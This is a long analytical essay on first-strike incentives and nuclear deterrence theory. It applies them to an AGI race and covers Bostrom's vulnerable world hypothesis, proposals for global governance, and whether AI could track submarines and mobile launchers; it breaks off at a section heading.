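# First-strike incentives from advanced AI and the choice between deterrence and global governance

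## First strikes, deterrence and decisive advantage

A first-strike incentive is a reason for one side to attack a rival before the rival can attack it or outgrow it. Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Strategists now apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, and to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. If such a system let one state or company defeat its rivals without suffering retaliation, its owner would have a reason to use it, and the rivals would have a reason to attack before it was built. Governments could act on the same reasons if they merely believed that such a system was close.

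Writers disagree about the remedy. Some want treaties or much stronger global governance. Others want their own country to win the race, or want rivals to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Still others recommend restraint and sturdier defences.

### Why secure retaliation deters

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. A rival has a second-strike capability if some of its forces would survive such an attack and could still retaliate. An attacker gains nothing by striking if it expects the surviving warheads to destroy its own cities, however many enemy weapons it eliminates. When both sides have this capability, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction.

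Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee this result. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Daniel Ellsberg (1960), then an economist at the American research institute RAND, warned that a retaliatory force could be so exposed that a surprise attack on it would look attractive. He favoured submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles. These are hard to destroy, and their survival does not depend on striking first.

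His counterexample to the idea that more missiles mean more deterrence was a plan to place unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of them, so they would do great damage if Washington struck first but add little to Soviet losses if Moscow did. Soviet leaders would therefore have more reason to fear an American attack and more to gain by striking first, which could leave the United States less safe.

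### Preemptive and preventive attack

A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967. A preventive attack, such as Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, aims to stop a rival from growing stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. Governments sometimes blur the difference. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" for both.

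A preemptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually is not, as the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The distinction also matters for policy, because the two kinds of attack have different causes. Better warning and better-protected forces can reassure a state that fears an imminent attack, but they do much less to reassure one that expects to be at a rival's mercy in five years.

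### How much fear makes a strike worthwhile

Ellsberg reduced the decision to strike preemptively to one number, which he called the critical risk. It is the probability of being attacked above which striking looks better to a leader than waiting.

Suppose a state values peace at 0 and a successful disarming strike at −10, since even a one-sided war brings some losses. It values being struck at −100, and a failed strike also at −100 because the rival would retaliate in full. If its strike has probability *s* of disarming the rival, striking has an expected value of −10*s* − 100(1 − *s*), or −100 + 90*s*. If the state puts the chance of being struck at *q*, waiting has an expected value of −100*q*. Striking has the higher expected value when *q* exceeds 1 − 0.9*s*.

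| Chance that a strike disarms the rival | Expected value of striking | Feared chance of attack above which striking beats waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −95.5 | 95.5% |
| 50% | −55 | 55% |
| 95% | −14.5 | 14.5% |

Peace is the best outcome in every row of the table. In the top row, a leader should strike first only if an enemy attack is almost certain, while in the bottom row a one-in-six chance of attack is enough to justify it. A technology that made disarming strikes reliable would therefore make ordinary levels of distrust dangerous, even if no leader became more aggressive.

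### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Each side's estimate of the chance of attack depends in turn on what its rival fears. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

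Schelling asked whether such suspicions could build on each other between two calculating players, and at first concluded that they largely could not. He gave each player a known probability of attacking irrationally or by accident. The payoffs were 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 for a simultaneous attack and −0.5 for being surprised. When both probabilities were 20%, both players still chose peace. When one was 80% and the other 20%, both attacked. The likelihood of attack either stayed at its original level or jumped to certainty, rather than rising gradually.

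The worked example shows the same abrupt shift. Suppose both states have a 95% chance of disarming each other, and each sees a 10% risk that the other will attack through accident or madness. Both wait, because 10% is below the 14.5% threshold for striking. If one side's estimate rises to 15%, that side should strike. A rival that knows this faces a nearly certain attack and should strike as well.

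A spiral does appear when fear changes the probability of an attack rather than the decision to make one. Schelling's burglar scene works this way if both men are nervous, since a frightened man is more likely to fire by mistake. Warning systems can produce the same effect even if nobody is nervous. A government that fears a surprise attack will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. The other government sees the added danger and lowers its own standard of evidence.

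Some invented figures show how the process works. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5% plus seven-tenths of the chance it assigns to an attack by the other. The estimates rise from 5% to 8.5%, then to about 11%, and pass 14.5% on the fifth adjustment. They would eventually settle near 17%. If strikes disarm the rival 95% of the time, war becomes the rational choice for both sides once the estimates pass 14.5%. If strikes work only 5% of the time, the threshold is 95.5%, far above 17%. Ellsberg suggested this pattern when he wrote that the interaction matters most where both sides' critical risks are low.

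The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1989 that this spiral does not occur between rational adversaries. Schelling's own first result supports this view, and his later models produce the spiral only when warning systems can err or people can panic. Both conditions are common in real crises, so the objection narrows the theory more than it refutes it. It also draws attention to warning systems. Schelling concluded that a state could gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's alert system.

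### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

Preventive war is puzzling because war destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. A rising state that fears attack could offer its worried rival generous terms. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon explained why this offer can fail even when both governments understand each other perfectly. The rising state cannot bind itself to stay generous once it is stronger, and no higher authority will enforce the bargain. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

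On Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, and a Russian promise to hold back was not worth proposing because it clearly could not be enforced. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon did not claim that it alone caused the war, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

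*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how large a coming shift in power must be for a declining state to attack first. In its model, two states bargain over territory in repeated rounds. The rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ, and a war would destroy a fraction *d* of the territory's value. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it will fight now whenever Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, for example, the declining state will fight when it expects a shift of more than 25 percentage points. The rising state cannot prevent this with concessions, because the most it can give immediately is one round's benefits, while its rival's loss of power is permanent.

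The formula also shows how nuclear weapons can remove the incentive for preventive war. If fighting would destroy at least half of what is at stake, preventive war would be worthwhile only if the odds were going to shift by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. A means of attack that avoided retaliation would lower *d* and restore the incentive.

Powell found the same mechanism behind preemptive attack. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. Bargaining breaks down when striking first, rather than being struck first, improves a state's odds by more than the same threshold. Fearon thought preventive motives were more common in practice than preemptive ones. He argued that even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that the advantage of striking first made peace impossible.

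His analysis also suggests that a rising state may avoid an attack if it can transfer or otherwise limit some of the sources of its new strength. European powers did something like this when they let rivals take compensating territory.

### Decisive strategic advantage, and why AI raises the question now

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue opponents in many ways, for instance by wrecking their infrastructure with cyberattacks, but could not stop nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could stop nuclear retaliation too, so only this second kind of lead is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense.

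The three think superintelligence could lead to such a monopoly because it could speed up all military innovation at once, including work on finding submarines or intercepting missiles. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) calls the wider danger a "Type-2a vulnerability", meaning a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so.

The expected pace of AI progress has made this a present concern. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. In the same collection, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. If the faster timetable is right and military power closely follows the technology,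 the balance of power between states could shift before diplomats have time to respond.

Researchers disagree about whether military power would follow. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that well-designed nuclear forces would survive the arrival of AGI, and he thinks a premeditated attempt to disarm a nuclear power is unlikely. He worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. Mueller's chapter adds that decisions to attack will depend on what leaders believe the technology can do, even if they are wrong. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail weighs a first strike in the same way as one that is right.

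### Racing, using a lead, and attacking the leader

Arguments about an AI race often run together three incentives that belong to different actors at different times.

Any state or company that might win the race has an incentive to speed up, either because it wants to win or because it fears what a rival would do after winning. This is true even if it has no plan to attack anyone. The danger is that competitors will rush, and Brundage argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. Formal models of the race are meant to capture this effect.

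A state that has gained a lead can have an incentive to strike even if it does not fear attack. In the worked example, a state whose strike works 95% of the time still prefers peace when it feels safe, because even victory is worth −10. But if victory brings lasting control and is worth +10, the same strike has an expected value of +4.5, which is better than peace. With that payoff, striking is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds about 91%. Secure retaliatory forces reduce the incentive by keeping that chance low. Mueller notes that a state that had built AGI might also attack defensively, to stop others from catching up.

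Those who are behind have the incentive to attack the leader, and it is strongest before the leader wins. Suppose a trailing state sees no risk of being struck but expects the leader's victory to leave it with terms worth −60. With the other values as before, attacking now is better than waiting if the attack has more than a 44% chance of success. If the state could use deniable sabotage, so that failure was worth −70 instead of −100, a 17% chance would be enough. This is the commitment problem again, and a leader's sincere promise to be mild does not solve it.

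Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to rivals. For a trailing state, the answer depends heavily on whether it thinks the leader's gains would last. Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, expecting to obtain the research through espionage and use it more effectively. A government with that plan would have little reason to bomb those firms' laboratories.

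## Bostrom's safe first strike and the case for global governance

If a technology made first strikes safe, better warning and sturdier forces might no longer keep the peace. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, argued in 2019 that only effective global governance could reliably protect such a world. He was writing about technology in general and named AI as one of several inventions that might create the danger.

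### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care. It also cannot put a ball back, meaning it cannot uninvent a technology.

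The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States cannot watch their territory closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit acts that almost everyone condemns.
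- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilization even if it cost them dearly.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He set the bar below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

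Some of the dangers Bostrom describes come from individuals. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few murderous people could ruin civilization. A Type-2a vulnerability involves far fewer actors, usually states, that can cause civilization-devastating harm and, "in the semi-anarchic default condition, face incentives to use that ability". A handful of states capable of a first strike are much more dangerous if fear of the other side would lead a normal leader to order one than if only one leader in a million ever would.

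### A less stable Cold War

Bostrom illustrates Type-2a with a "safe first strike" scenario set in an altered Cold War. Many nuclear strategists believe relations between the superpowers had become more stable by the mid-1960s, once both had a reasonably secure second-strike capability. Before then, American war planners leaned much more towards preemptively attacking Soviet nuclear forces in a crisis.

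This stability depended on physical facts that could have been different. Strategists thought missile submarines were practically impossible to eliminate in an opening attack. Keeping bombers constantly in the air was another option, but it was expensive and made accidents more likely. Enough hardened missile silos could also protect one side's deterrent, but so many missiles would threaten the other side's. Soviet road-mobile launchers, which were harder to hit, arrived only in 1985.

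Bostrom changes three of these facts. He imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, and nuclear weapons so fragile that one explosion destroys others over a much wider radius. He also imagines that missile launches are very hard to detect, so neither side can fire its missiles before the enemy's arrive. Under those conditions, it might have been impossible to secure a second-strike capability. The side that struck first would have survived fairly unharmed, or would have believed so, since war planners largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter. By Ellsberg's calculation, far less fear would then have justified a strike.

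A first strike would be even more tempting if it brought material gains. Some scholars think that conquest has become less profitable in modern economies and that this has helped keep the peace. Bostrom suggests that new manufacturing or energy technology could reverse this trend by making land and raw materials more valuable.

### Gambling with everyone's safety

Civilization could also suffer devastation that nobody intended. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed them. In 1954 nuclear scientists misjudged the role of one lithium isotope in the Castle Bravo bomb, which exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 6 they had predicted.

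Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done if careful work had left a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and settling the question would have taken another ten years. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would have feared that Germany would go ahead, and they might have tested the bomb to prevent a Nazi monopoly.

Bostrom classes this as a Type-2a vulnerability because rivalry gives each side a reason to run a risk that falls on everyone. A country with 4% of the world's population that accepts a 1% chance of universal death imposes 96% of the expected deaths on foreigners. He gives a possible real example, a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a competitor willing to take bigger risks.

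### Why other remedies fall short

Bostrom arrives at global governance largely by ruling out the alternatives. The most direct alternative is to give up dangerous technology. Stopping all technological development would mean ending inventive work almost everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive first or soon afterwards. This would delay the danger, but it would not solve the problem if attackers still had the advantage once both kinds of technology were mature.

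Changing motives is more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities than for dangers from individuals, because only a few governments would have to change. A safe first strike would be much less frightening if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom thinks such a change would be difficult to bring about and would give only partial protection.

One state's caution may also achieve little, because its rivals still have the same technology and the same reasons to use it. In the superintelligence example, a careful developer may lose the lead to a reckless one.

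Domestic surveillance might stop a terrorist from building a weapon, but it does not remove a government's own reasons to attack. It could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations effectively. Bostrom allows that better monitoring might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it equally plausible that, without a reliable way to settle international disputes, stronger domestic control would increase the danger overall.

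### What global governance would do

Once effective global governance exists, Bostrom writes, "the solution becomes trivial". The governing institution would forbid all states from using the technology destructively. In the nuclear case, it could order states to dismantle their weapons, and it could carry out inspections as intrusive as needed to prevent rebuilding. It could also keep some nuclear weapons itself, as insurance against a state that broke the rules. He expects similar problems could arise from biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing, swarms of killer drones or AI.

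Bostrom has in mind a global institution with strong but narrow powers. It would need to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate races to develop potential black balls, but it would not need to make states cooperate on most other matters.

He also argues against waiting until a black ball is in sight. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and humanity spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments need time to agree that a problem exists, negotiate terms and build institutions, and one reluctant country can delay the process for years. A new technology might leave much less time. The Montreal Protocol succeeded in dealing with damage to the ozone layer, which shows that states can sometimes solve such problems, but it did not require them to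 give up their main means of defence.

Bostrom claims only to have found one reason for stronger global governance, and the weight of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not judge whether this reason outweighs the objections, and he does not recommend world government.

### Would one dominant state be enough?

The governing power could be a single state rather than a multilateral body. Bostrom writes that a superpower would satisfy the hypothesis if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. Such a state would have a decisive strategic advantage.

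Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government without any agreement between governments. By default, the project's governing board would decide whose instructions the system followed. If AI then rapidly improved itself to superintelligence, the board could gain control over much of the world.

Bostrom's concession therefore leaves room for a national bid for dominance, but it concerns a state that is already dominant. A state still seeking dominance would be acting in the semi-anarchic world, where rivals that expected to lose would have the preventive motive that Fearon and Powell described. The state would also be tempted to neglect safety to stay ahead. Anyone who used Bostrom's argument to defend such a bid would have to show that these dangers were smaller than those of trying to build shared institutions.

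The 2019 paper does not make that comparison or require the governing power to use only legitimate means. A government convinced that someone would soon dominate the world could accept everything in the paper and conclude that it should try to do so first. Rejecting that conclusion requires further arguments about the risks of war and accidents, and about whether one country has the right to rule the others.

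### Does the argument assume its own answer?

Part of Bostrom's conclusion is true by definition. He attributes the problem to the semi-anarchic condition, which he defines partly by the lack of a reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Effective global governance is such a way, so it would remove part of the cause he identifies.

Bostrom's case against other remedies is more informative, since a government might otherwise expect domestic policing or its own good behaviour to protect it. But he does not explain how states that distrust each other would create the authority they need. The fear that makes a first strike attractive also gives them reasons to refuse inspection or hide weapons. Hidden weapons become more valuable as disarmament proceeds, because ten secret warheads give little advantage over a rival with a thousand but an enormous one over a rival with none.

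Bostrom recognizes some of these difficulties. His definition of strong governance requires cooperation to hold even when states have powerful reasons to cheat or stay out, and he notes that a nuclear disarmament agreement might also have to cover conventional forces. An authority with its own arsenal could deter cheating, but the great powers would first have to agree on who controlled it. After 1945, the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed to win the necessary agreement.

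### The missing alternative of deterrence

Bostrom does not include deterrence between states in his list of remedies, even though he credits it with much of the stability of the Cold War. He considers deterrence as a countermeasure only against individual wrongdoers, and objects that some of them would not care about punishment. That objection applies much less to governments, which usually want to survive.

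Much of the omission comes from how Bostrom set up his example. He chooses technical conditions under which a second-strike capability might be impossible, so retaliation has already failed before he considers remedies. If deterrence still worked, a first strike would not be attractive and the example would not be a Type-2a vulnerability. This is fair in a thought experiment, but it means the argument applies to AI only if AI would defeat every practical means of protecting a deterrent.

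If AI weakened today's defences, states might well find new ways to deter a first strike. During the Cold War they protected their vulnerable forces without any world authority, and similar measures could make attacking riskier again. Bostrom's argument depends on the stronger claim that such efforts would fail or come too late.

There is still a case for wanting something more dependable than deterrence. Bostrom cites a study of near misses that put the chance of avoiding a US–Soviet nuclear war below 50%, and President Kennedy's view that the Cuban missile crisis had carried a risk of between one in three and one in two. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger was always very low. The Cold War is good evidence for deterrence if they are right, but a poor model for a long period of AI rivalry if the higher estimates are correct.

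Retaliation is also unsuited to preventing a reckless launch of superintelligence. If the system escaped human control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to retaliate. A threat could help only if rivals could detect the project and act before the launch.

### The danger of permanent capture

A world authority might prevent one catastrophe but cause another. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress could end, because the rulers might never allow anyone to try a better system. He adds that technology could remove the usual limits on tyranny, since an AI police force could put down any revolt and robots could replace the workers rulers now depend on. He says little more about the dangers of global governance because he considers them well known.

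The 15% threshold makes this danger especially important, because civilization might recover from losing 15% of its people but not from a permanent tyranny. Someone who cared mainly about the distant future could therefore accept the vulnerable world hypothesis and still reject a world authority if it brought even a small risk of permanent capture.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok takes this objection further and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. Many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on their own populations. A world government could still face civil wars and might use nuclear weapons in them. Rulers who wanted to stay in power would have reasons to suppress dissent, block inventions that strengthened their opponents and develop dangerous technologies for themselves. Tabarrok also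 doubts that greater power would lead to better decisions, because many governments still pay harmful farm and fossil-fuel subsidies that they already have the power to end.

Bostrom's defenders reply that Tabarrok treats an analysis as a recommendation, and that the world could have strong governance of one dangerous field without a world government. This reply is reasonable for Type-2a, since inspectors would mainly need to watch a few states and large organizations, whereas Tabarrok mainly objects to the surveillance of every citizen. But an institution able to overrule a great power on a matter of national survival would be very powerful, and it is hard to see what would keep it within its original limits.

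### Extreme cases and friendlier worlds

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, criticized an early draft of Bostrom's paper for looking for new benefits of governance but not for new dangers. He compared this to changing the law on the basis of extreme cases. He argued that an unlikely scenario in which weak governance leads to disaster should count for little until someone has compared it with equally unlikely scenarios in which strong governance causes one.

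Hanson also said he had seen no data showing that individuals and small groups were becoming more destructive. This seriously challenges the idea that anyone may soon be able to destroy a city. It does not affect Type-2a, because states have clearly become more destructive. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and none before 1945. His demand for a balanced comparison does apply to Type-2a, and Bostrom's paper does not meet it because it leaves others to weigh the costs.

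Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more sympathetic. He sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that even without stronger governance, humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable. Both hypotheses can be true, since a technology that would probably kill a fifth of humanity but not the rest would make the world vulnerable by Bostrom's standard but leave it friendly by Nielsen's.

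Nielsen says that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies and their interactions. He had long assumed that the world was friendly, but he takes the hypothesis seriously. He calls Bostrom's remedy extreme and suspects that there are alternatives, though he does not say which is best. His most developed suggestion is surveillance with strong built-in guarantees of liberty, which might detect catastrophic threats without giving the authorities general power over citizens. For rival states, such surveillance would be useful mainly if it let inspectors confirm that a country was obeying a treaty without learning its other secrets.

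### From prohibition to shared ownership

By 2025 Bostrom was looking for arrangements that existing governments and companies might accept. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies, open to investors worldwide, develop AGI under rules set by a host government. Rival governments could buy shares too, perhaps with a cap of 20% per country. The host would promise not to nationalize the companies or force foreign investors to sell.

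The shares are meant to give rivals a stake in the leader's success, so that they have less reason to race or resort to "desperate acts of sabotage". In the earlier worked example, suppose shares improved the trailing state's outcome after a leader's victory from −60 to −30. The state would then need a 78% chance of success before attacking, up from 44%, and a 67% chance before attempting deniable sabotage, up from 17%.

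These benefits depend on whether the trailing state expects the leader to honour its shares, so they are subject to Fearon's commitment problem. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore foreign shareholders, because property rights are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them.

Bostrom proposes several safeguards. A company could place data centres in different countries, which could seize them if the host broke its promises. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to the data centres in the host country. With nine key-holders, for instance, the computers might need signed messages from at least four countries to keep running. No single government could then stop the project, but any six could stop it by withholding their messages. These controls would have to keep working as the AI became more capable, without the host being able to remove them.

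Bostrom does not expect the plan to end the race. The United States might still refuse to sell its best systems abroad, and China might continue its own programme even if it owned shares in American firms. He says the current level of foreign participation is "certainly not enough" to make rivals give up, though it might make them hurry less. Governments could add arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts. He also leaves open a version of the plan in which the United States suppresses competitors to favour a single company, which would bring it closer to a national bid for dominance.

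Bostrom prefers the open investment model to a nationalized American project partly because the American project would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership and control. A project run by the United Nations would be more inclusive, but he doubts that today's powerful states would support it or that it could move fast enough. It would also have trouble keeping secrets if it drew staff from nearly 200 countries. In a preamble to a later version of the paper, he describes open investment as "basically the status quo" and says that he does not hold the view with great conviction.

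The proposal differs from the 2019 argument more in what Bostrom thinks is achievable than in its diagnosis. In 2019, he saw the slowness of international negotiations as a reason to start building strong institutions early, but by 2025, with AGI possibly close, he saw it as a reason to use existing company law and property rights. He intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence and remains open to wider cooperation if it becomes possible. But shared ownership does not provide the power to stop a determined state, which was the central requirement of his earlier case.

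Bostrom has continued to favour partial cooperation. In a 2026 interview with Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, he said that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization. He wanted more cooperation between major powers and suggested that Chinese and American investors buy shares in each other's AI companies.

His recent work also gives more attention to the harm of delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues against a global ban by considering only the interests of people alive today. If they can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it would raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone exceeded about 97%. When he allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, the best course is often to develop AGI quickly and then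 pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper's calculation explicitly excludes future generations, so it does not overturn Bostrom's earlier concern with civilization's long-term survival. Its simplest version also treats the launch as a single decision for humanity, but in a race, the government or company that wants a brief pause may not be the one that decides when to launch.

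## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

Bostrom made up the conditions that made the first strike in his scenario safe. Whether AI could create similar conditions depends on the details of submarines, satellites, launchers and interceptors. Most specialists who have examined those details think a reliable disarming strike is unlikely. Their case is strongest if known technology improves gradually, and a sudden jump in AI capability would challenge it much more.

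### What the attacker would have to do

The nuclear powers protect their weapons in different ways. The United States has bombers and missiles in silos and on submarines. Russia and China also have road-mobile launchers, large trucks that carry and fire missiles, while Britain relies on submarines alone. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to find all of its rival's weapons and destroy them almost simultaneously, before any could be launched.

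Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace set out the problem in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to defeat a rival's nuclear retaliation. A state could destroy the rival's whole arsenal, cut the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles after launch. It could also combine these methods, so that each had to stop only what the others missed.

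Destroying a rival's whole arsenal requires a near-perfect strike. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 97% chance of destroying each, three survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 5% (0.97^100).

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 10 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 5% | 0.01% |
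| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

In the earlier worked example, a state that expected lasting control from victory needed about a 91% chance of success before striking was better than peace. A 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher falls just short of that threshold against an arsenal of 100. Smaller arsenals are much more vulnerable, and a state that fears for its deterrent can make it more secure by building more launchers.

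The table assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If one type of decoy fools the attacker's software, it will probably do so many times, and many launchers will survive. But a single software flaw might let an attacker disable every launcher at once. The odds would then depend mainly on whether that one method worked, which nobody could test in advance.

Interceptors also improve the attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation. If they can shoot down nine in ten of the missiles that survive a 97% effective strike, and each missile carries one warhead, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 5% to 74%. A mediocre missile defence is therefore much more useful to the side that strikes first. It would help little against a surviving submarine, which Winter-Levy said could carry as many as 200 warheads. Even with a 99% chance of intercepting each warhead, the chance of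 stopping all 200 would be only 13%.

An unprovoked attack would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons to be attractive to a leader. But a leader who was certain that the rival was about to launch might accept a strike that left three of its 100 missiles intact, because waiting would mean facing all of them. Partial improvements in targeting can therefore make a crisis more dangerous without making a surprise attack in peacetime attractive.

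### The earlier case for counterforce

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they renewed the warning seventeen years later. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that more accurate weapons had made hardened silos easier to destroy and that better sensors had made mobile forces easier to find. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also saw a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020).

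These arguments were right about the trend, but they did not establish that an attacker who could find some launchers could follow all of them. According to a research proposal that the Stanton Foundation (2021) offered as a model for applicants, nobody had fully described how different sensors could work together to track targets over time and in all conditions. Detailed technical studies have since examined the problem for submarines and for trucks.

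### Finding submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that another submarine can come very close without hearing them. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why better software has limits. A detection program must repeatedly decide whether a sound is a submarine or background noise. If it is too sensitive, it raises constant false alarms, but making it less sensitive causes it to miss quiet submarines. A network that made a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in every 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms an hour.

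The submarines also move, sometimes into water that the hunters have already searched. In the standard model of random search, hunters who need a week to sweep an area once have a 63% chance of finding a given submarine in that week and a 95% chance of finding it within three weeks. If there are ten submarines, the chance of finding all of them within three weeks is only about 60%. The hunters would also have to trail each submarine they found until the attack.

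Radar satellites offer little help in finding submarines. Fast, shallow submarines raise waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. But a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves, according to Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024).

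Sanchez's *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* surveyed quantum sensors, AI, satellites, advanced acoustic sensors and underwater lasers as ways to detect nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). He found AI the most promising, when used to process data from passive sonar, which listens without giving away its own position. The improvements described in the unclassified literature were incremental. The published study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez 2026), concluded that a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

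American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and stay closer to home, in waters that their navies can defend with mines, aircraft and attack submarines. Stefanick argues that new sensors and drones will help the defending navies more than those hunting far from home, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast. The American fleet of attack submarines, which would help hunt Russian and Chinese ones, also shrank from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

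Winter-Levy noted that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Stupples, an academic at City St George's, University of London, argues that AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are again changing the contest between submarines and the forces hunting them. These technologies could plausibly give one side a temporary advantage, but the US advantage in the Cold War never came close to making a complete disarming strike possible.

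### Tracking mobile launchers

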